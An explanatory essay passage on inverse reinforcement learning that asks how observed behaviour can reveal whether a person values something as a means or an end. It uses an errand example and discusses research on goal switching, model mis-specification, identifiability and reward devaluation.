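to the reward throughout the stretch leaves every action probability the same.

This flexibility makes the algorithm exact, but it also means the algorithm can't distinguish a means from an end. Within each stretch, the algorithm accepts any reward that satisfies the equations, including one that shaping has moved from the bread to the cash.

The preference for few switches tends to favour one lasting goal. With limited data, the algorithm missed some of the true switches in the gridworld. With exact probabilities, it can't find more switches than there really are, because the true rewards are always one possible solution. Shehab and colleagues see this preference as an advantage because it gives a simpler explanation when the data are uncertain.

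But a person whose wants change can look like someone with one lasting goal. Suppose the walker wants only to reach the cash machine when they have no cash, the bakery when they have cash, and home when they have a loaf. If the state includes the cash and the loaf, their behaviour depends only on the current state. Some fixed reward can always reproduce such behaviour, so the algorithm would detect no switches. If the state leaves out the cash and the loaf, the algorithm could make the opposite mistake and detect switches in someone with one lasting goal. The number of switches it detects therefore depends partly on what the observer chose to record.

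Shehab and colleagues also tried a prior under which the reward at every step is a mixture of a few shared patterns. In their simulation, the importance of a home square and a water square drifted over time. Given the exact action probabilities, the method learned rewards that also worked in a grid with added barriers. The resulting policy scored −1.252 there, compared with −1.250 for the policy from the true rewards and −1.324 for one from a single fixed reward (closer to zero is better). The researchers had built the true rewards themselves, so they knew that the prior described them correctly. A prior can evidently help a great deal when it matches how the person's rewards are built.

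### Choosing the number of intentions

PRISM, the switching model of Sheng and colleagues, needs the number of intentions in advance. Researchers usually choose such a number by comparing held-out log-likelihoods.

| Number of intentions | Mice in the labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
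| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the mice. They reasoned that the labyrinth has two explicit behavioural events, seeking water and going home, and that exploration accounts for the third intention. Using three also allowed a direct comparison with the earlier method SWIRL. Adding a fourth intention makes a typical 500-step trajectory nearly seven trillion times as likely under the model. The scores keep improving more slowly from there, although Sheng and colleagues describe them as reaching a plateau.

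Another way to choose is to use information criteria, which subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood for each number that a model has to estimate. The penalty is 1 under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and half the logarithm of the number of observations under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Each extra intention for the mice adds 508 rewards and 129 network weights. With about 95,000 actions in the training data, an extra intention has to improve the log-likelihood by about 3,650 to give a better BIC score. By a rough calculation from the training scores, the fourth intention improves it by about 5,340, the fifth by 4,200 and the sixth by 2,390. The best score would therefore be at five intentions under BIC and at six or more under AIC.

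For the robot arm, the held-out score was still rising quickly at six intentions. Sheng and colleagues presented four because, with five or more, the segments became very short and the new intentions captured brief adjustments of the gripper. They acknowledge that the score keeps improving after the extra intentions no longer correspond to anything one can name. This may be partly because PRISM has access to the action it has to predict, so each new intention gives it another way to fit that action.

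Choosing intentions that people can name is sensible if the aim is a readable description, but it doesn't favour ends over means, since "grasp" is as easy to name as "home". Sheng and colleagues also tried a version of PRISM with an explicit prior on how intentions follow one another. It predicted behaviour about as well as the version without the prior, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. So noticeably different rewards can yield similar predictions, and the held-out score gives little reason to choose between them.

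### When the wrong goal predicts better

A model with the right goal can even predict behaviour less accurately than a model with the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%.

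The same can happen with log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Suppose the model with the wrong goal gives a probability of 0.99 to what the person does on each boring day and 0.01 to what they do on day 100. Its total log-likelihood is −5.6. A model with the right goal that gives each day's behaviour a probability of 0.94 scores lower, at −6.2, although it predicts behaviour far better on the only day that distinguishes the two explanations. It would need to give a probability of nearly 0.95 every day to score higher.

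Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that someone working toward a goal will do a boring task differently from someone who enjoys it, so a model with the right goal should make better detailed predictions. They think this is reasonable but note that language models that predicted each word from the previous few did better than those based on grammatical structure, contrary to what linguists expected. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

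Testing a model on held-back data doesn't help if all the data leaves out the later outcome the person was working toward. Steinhardt and Evans note that records of behaviour often consist of short snapshots of many people, or follow one person only online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the internship that followed. A model in which the student loves reading course notes may then pass every available test.

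Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* distinguishes this problem from overfitting. More data corrects overfitting but may not correct a model with the wrong form. For example, a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can match that part well however many points we collect there, but fitting it to another part would give a different line. Similarly, a segmenting method could overcome the overfitting described earlier and still attribute the wrong goals to the person.

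Wrong assumptions about planning can have the same effect. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she planned well apart from random mistakes, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. That probability never became very high in a model that also allowed her to give extra weight to immediate effort.

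### Why simplicity is not enough

In the errand example, an observer can sometimes avoid these problems by preferring the simplest explanation. A reward for bread alone is simpler than the nervous walker's rewards, so the observer would rule out the nervous walker, and would almost certainly be right.

This works only because we have already decided how the walker plans. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who must infer both a person's reward function and their planner, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and show that some absurd planner-reward pairs are about as simple as any explanation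 can be.

In one of these, the planner ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, so the reward can be zero everywhere. In another, the planner considers only the next step, and the reward is 1 for whatever action the person takes and 0 for anything else. Under this second explanation, the person on the errand values every step toward the machine as an end in itself. Both explanations are simple because the program for each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and any correct explanation must be able to produce that behaviour anyway.

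Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation either. A person who likes bread and is fairly good at pursuing what they like behaves exactly like one who hates bread and is equally good at pursuing what they hate. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a realistic explanation will be longer than the absurd ones, because it must describe people's many particular biases. They support this with evidence about human judgement but do not prove it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short.

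Unlike the ambiguities discussed earlier, this one remains when the observer watches the person in more environments. Because of this ambiguity, for any reward function that fits the behaviour, Mindermann and Armstrong can't rule out that a machine maximizing it would lose at least half as much as it could by choosing the worst possible policy for the worst possible reward.

Segmenting methods avoid the absurd explanations by fixing the planner beforehand, but the result depends on which planner is chosen. PRISM's planner acts as if the present want will last forever, which makes the cash machine look like an end. Cundy and Filan's planner uses a set of skills to pursue one lasting reward, so the cash machine can be a means. Preferring short descriptions does not guarantee that we choose the right planner.

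Mindermann and Armstrong don't think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. The researchers hope that a few modest assumptions about planning and rewards will be enough to infer the rest from plentiful data. They describe one existing method as a promising first attempt. It starts with a model of a planner that makes random mistakes and adjusts the model to fit a person's systematic ones.

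In the errand example, an observer might assume that only one person in a thousand enjoys visiting cash machines. If those people would walk exactly as everyone else does, the probability that this walker is one of them stays at one in a thousand, however many mornings the observer watches. The observer would almost always be right to call the machine a means, but that conclusion would come entirely from the initial assumption.

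## Observations that can tell a means from an end

An observer assumes that one person in a thousand enjoys visiting cash machines. The observer can learn more about whether a walker is one of them only on a morning when those people would behave differently from everyone else. Suppose the bakery starts taking cards, and everyone knows it. Someone who enjoys the machine still goes there with probability 0.8, while someone who wants only bread goes there by mistake with probability 0.1. Each visit now makes the odds that the walker enjoys the machine eight times higher. The probability is still below 1% after one visit but about 80% after four.

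### Changed routes and removed ends

The card reader changes how the person can get the bread but not how good the bread is. An observer can also watch on a day when the bakery is shut and the person can't get the bread there. Another useful change is a new cash machine near the bakery, with the old one still closer to home, as in the town with two machines. If the person knows about the change before leaving home, the three readings of the errand predict the following.

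| Change | Likes every stop | Only the bread matters | Wants change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery takes cards | Visits the machine | Skips the machine | Visits the machine |
| The bakery is shut | Visits the machine | Stays at home | Visits the machine |
| A machine opens near the bakery | Uses the new machine | Uses the new machine | Uses the old machine |

An observer can identify the person who wants only bread by how they respond to the card reader and the closure, and the person whose wants change by how they respond to the new machine.

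Someone who skips the machine may still like it a little. In the original errand, stopping there delays the bread by one step, which lowers the bread's discounted value by 0.81. If the person gets a reward of x at the machine, stopping adds 0.9x, so they stop only if x is more than 0.9. The card reader therefore can't reveal a weaker liking. When the bakery is shut, there is no bread to delay, so even a small liking justifies the trip unless the walk is a burden.

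A visit on a day when the bakery is shut is harder to interpret than a missed visit. The walker may not have heard about the closure, or may be going out of habit. They may also need cash for tomorrow's market, which would make the machine a means to an end the observer left out. Staying at home is therefore good evidence that the machine was only a means to the bread, while going despite knowing about the closure shows that something other than this morning's bread explains the visit.

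### Several environments, or several people

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) identifies rewards by changing the routes available to an agent. In its example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x, passing through another square, y, when it can. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in the paper's simulations, the reward at y must then be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

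Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of them. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble, which sends it to the worst state forever with probability α and otherwise to the best. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range of possible values for α to find the value at which the agent is indifferent. This gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. One experiment can test many states at once, so nine states need at most 15 experiments for a precision of 0.01.

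The method works because a state that the agent can never leave cannot be a step toward anything else. If the cash machine no longer leads to the bakery, its value comes only from being there, and someone who wants only bread would value it no more than any other street corner. Closing the bakery for a morning has much the same effect, because going to the cash machine that morning doesn't help the person get bread there.

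Amin and Singh think it is unrealistic for an observer to have so much control. In their simulations, the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. They report that it was effective to choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

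An observer who knows how often the person makes each mistake may need only two situations. The formula of Cao and colleagues for the rewards that fit a policy applies to each situation, and if the reward function is the same in both, then

(1/β) log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

where the subscripts mark the two situations. The observer knows everything here except the two value functions, v₁ and v₂. There is one equation for each state and action, so a street with nine places and three actions gives 27 equations for 18 unknown values, but some of the equations may repeat information that others already contain. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the number of independent equations is one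 less than the number of unknowns, which here means 17.

This condition is often easy to meet. It held in all 100 of the paper's tests with randomly generated environments of 18 states and five actions. On a grid of 100 squares, it was enough to change the share of random movement from 20% to 40%, or to change only the discount factor. However, Cao and colleagues warn that if the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the observed choices can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

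A change in patience can distinguish the bread lover from the nervous walker, who goes to the bakery only to get rid of the cash. The two behave identically at a discount factor of 0.9. If both have a discount factor of 0.8, the value of reaching the machine falls from 5.90 to 3.28 for the bread lover but rises to 6.64 for the nervous walker, because the unpleasant steps that follow now count for less. At this lower discount factor, with β = 1, the bread lover continues 47% of the time from two steps before the machine, and the nervous walker 61%.

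Comparing behaviour at different levels of patience doesn't always identify the reward, though. When moves are predictable, two discount factors are enough only if all the states are linked, and taking the cash breaks that link. A more contrived set of rewards could still match the bread lover's behaviour under both discount factors. A card reader is more useful for ruling out the nervous walker, who has no reason to visit the bakery without cash to get rid of.

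Combining different people's behaviour works only if they want the same things. According to the paper on multiple experts, a single person who adapts to a changing environment can serve as several demonstrators, so an observer could compare the same walker before and after the bakery gets its card reader. But some environments seldom change. Rawat and Rust write that Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past behaviour says little about what a lower tax would do. Economists instead used a model to infer buyers' preferences, which required more assumptions about how people choose.

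No number of demonstrators can fully identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. A walker might be happier on sunny mornings wherever they are, but nobody could learn this from their choices. Predictions can still be good when the reward is ambiguous. In a test on a grid with changing wind, four demonstrators in different wind conditions were enough to find the best policy for new conditions, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

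### Devaluation and habit

Psychologists have long used a version of the removed-end test on animals. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of pressing. They then paired one of the foods with an injection that made the rats ill. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food, those that had learned to dislike the food they had pressed for pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the other food.

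No food came during the test, so the rats couldn't learn directly that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food made them ill. A walker who gets food poisoning from the bakery's bread and doesn't go to the machine the next morning has made the same connection. The result shows that pressing was a means to the food, but not whether the rats wanted the food for its taste or to relieve their hunger.

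According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams was the first to find that extensive training makes rats' lever pressing insensitive to devaluation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) describes such pressing as a habit, which an animal performs more automatically and without the goal in memory.

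An IRL method treats a habit as evidence of a terminal goal. The softmax rule assumes that people act on current Q-values, so if someone keeps walking steadily toward the machine after the bread has become worthless, the method can explain this only by placing a reward at the machine or assuming another end beyond it.

In an experiment reported in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), after illness had put rats off sucrose pellets, they ate far fewer of them. They still pressed a lever as much as other rats while pressing delivered no pellets, but they pressed less than the others once it delivered pellets again. Their earlier pressing was therefore poor evidence of what they wanted.

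An obstacle might help distinguish a habit from a want. If the usual street to the machine is closed, a person who wants to get there will look for another way, while someone who only turns left out of habit may not. Closing both the street and the bakery is therefore a better test than closing the bakery alone.

The evidence that repetition creates habits is weaker for people. One early laboratory study found the effect, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found that repetition didn't make people less sensitive to devaluation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests that some apparent habits arose because the experiment hadn't made the reward unattractive enough, so participants still wanted the food and had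 a good reason to keep responding.

### Choices between partial records

These tests also require the observer to know what the person believes. If the bakery began taking cards a month ago and the walker hasn't noticed, an observer who assumes the walker has noticed will conclude that they like the machine.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs by using a different kind of data. They ask a person to choose between two short records of behaviour. In their model, the person gives a record that ends in state s_T the score

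R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

where V is the future reward the person expects from the final state, whether or not they are right. If one record scores d more than the other, the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The method estimates R and V together. A method that leaves out V can conflate reward and value, as Marklund and colleagues later showed.

The observer can distinguish V from rewards because V counts only once, at the end, while rewards count at every step. Suppose two equally long records start in the same place and end at home with a loaf, but one passes a cash machine and the other a post office. The final state is the same, so V cancels. Someone who wants only bread chooses each record half the time, while someone who gets a reward of 3 at the machine chooses the cash machine record 95% of the time. These rates hold even if the person wrongly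 believes that the bakery refuses cards.

The observer also needs pairs in which the two records start in different states. If both records in every pair start in the same state, potential-based shaping changes their scores by the same amount, so the observer can again move reward from the bread to the cash without affecting any choice.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works if the person's preferences among complete futures follow some reward function, and their choices between records match their preferences among the futures they imagine following each one. The effect of where a record ends must also eventually wear off in those imagined futures. Under these conditions, if R and V fit all the person's choices, R ranks complete futures correctly, even if the person's beliefs are false.

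In a test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through an outer wall and emerge on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. When no pair of records ended in the same state, the method needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten seconds a choice, that would take a real person more than 40 hours. The method learned faster when it used only records that ended in the same state.

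The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes. The method can infer the wrong reward if people instead judge how good the decisions in each record are and have false beliefs about the consequences of those decisions. The records must also show enough of the outcome for the person to judge whether it meets their goals, such as whether the walker on the errand got the bread.

### Values that explain other values

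Another approach is to look at how a person's values fit together. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes that the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is its intrinsic value and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that it may affect. Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if it doesn't.

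On the errand, suppose bread is worth 10 and no bread 0, and the walker believes having cash raises the chance of getting bread from 5% to 95%. Cash then raises the expected value from 0.5 to 9.5, an impact of 9. If the observer knows from other evidence that the walker values having cash at 9, the bread accounts for all of it. If the walker values it at 11, the other 2 must be intrinsic value or come from an outcome the observer has left out. Once the walker believes a card works equally well, the impact of having cash falls to zero.

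In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An IRL method might infer only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. An observer who considers how her values are related could infer that she wants to avoid flu. Observers can use the same reasoning to predict values a person has never had a chance to show, such as not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom.

The paper does not test the proposal experimentally. The observer would also need to know a lot about people's beliefs and likely ends. For example, Miriam might have had the vaccination only because her employer required it.

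An observer can get some of this information by asking people. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. If our walker says that they go to the cash machine to buy bread, the observer learns from one answer what years of watching the same walk every morning could not show. The observer can also ask whether the walker would still go if the bakery took cards, without waiting for that to happen.

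People may not be able to report everything that matters, however. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She sincerely rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, but she still plans lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that she still values aspects of her former religious life, and that these values survive in how she divides up her options. One could instead call this a habit of thought. Either way, asking Masha about her values might not reveal how she divides up her options, although this can change what she eats.

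### A means that has become an end

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it can buy, but many come to want it for itself, sometimes more than they want to spend it. Suppose that after years of fetching cash for bread, our walker has come to like having a full wallet. They still go to the cash machine when the bakery takes cards or is shut, and they take another route when the usual street is closed. When asked why, they say they just like having cash on them.

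These results would be good evidence that having cash is now an end for this person. Someone who had always liked a full wallet would produce the same results, so they can't show that the cash was once only a means. But the observer can tell what the person wants now without knowing how the want began.

The observer has to test for the right want. A person who loves money, rather than banknotes, gains nothing by visiting a cash machine, because a withdrawal leaves them no richer. A better test would be whether they keep earning and saving when there is nothing they want to buy, although they might still be saving for security.

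The same years of repetition could also have produced a habit, so a long history of visits doesn't show which of the two has happened. And if the walker's wants changed during those years, combining early and late mornings breaks the assumption that one reward function explains them all. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, when two situations differ enough, either exactly one reward function, up to a constant, fits both or none does. If none fits, the walker's wants may have changed, or the observer may have the wrong model of how the walker chooses.

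Mill thought that money can become part of a person's happiness. Having cash would then be an instance of happiness rather than a cause of it, just as lingering in the bakery is an instance of a leisurely morning. Shutting the bakery can't distinguish this from wanting cash purely for its own sake, because the walker would go to the machine in both cases.
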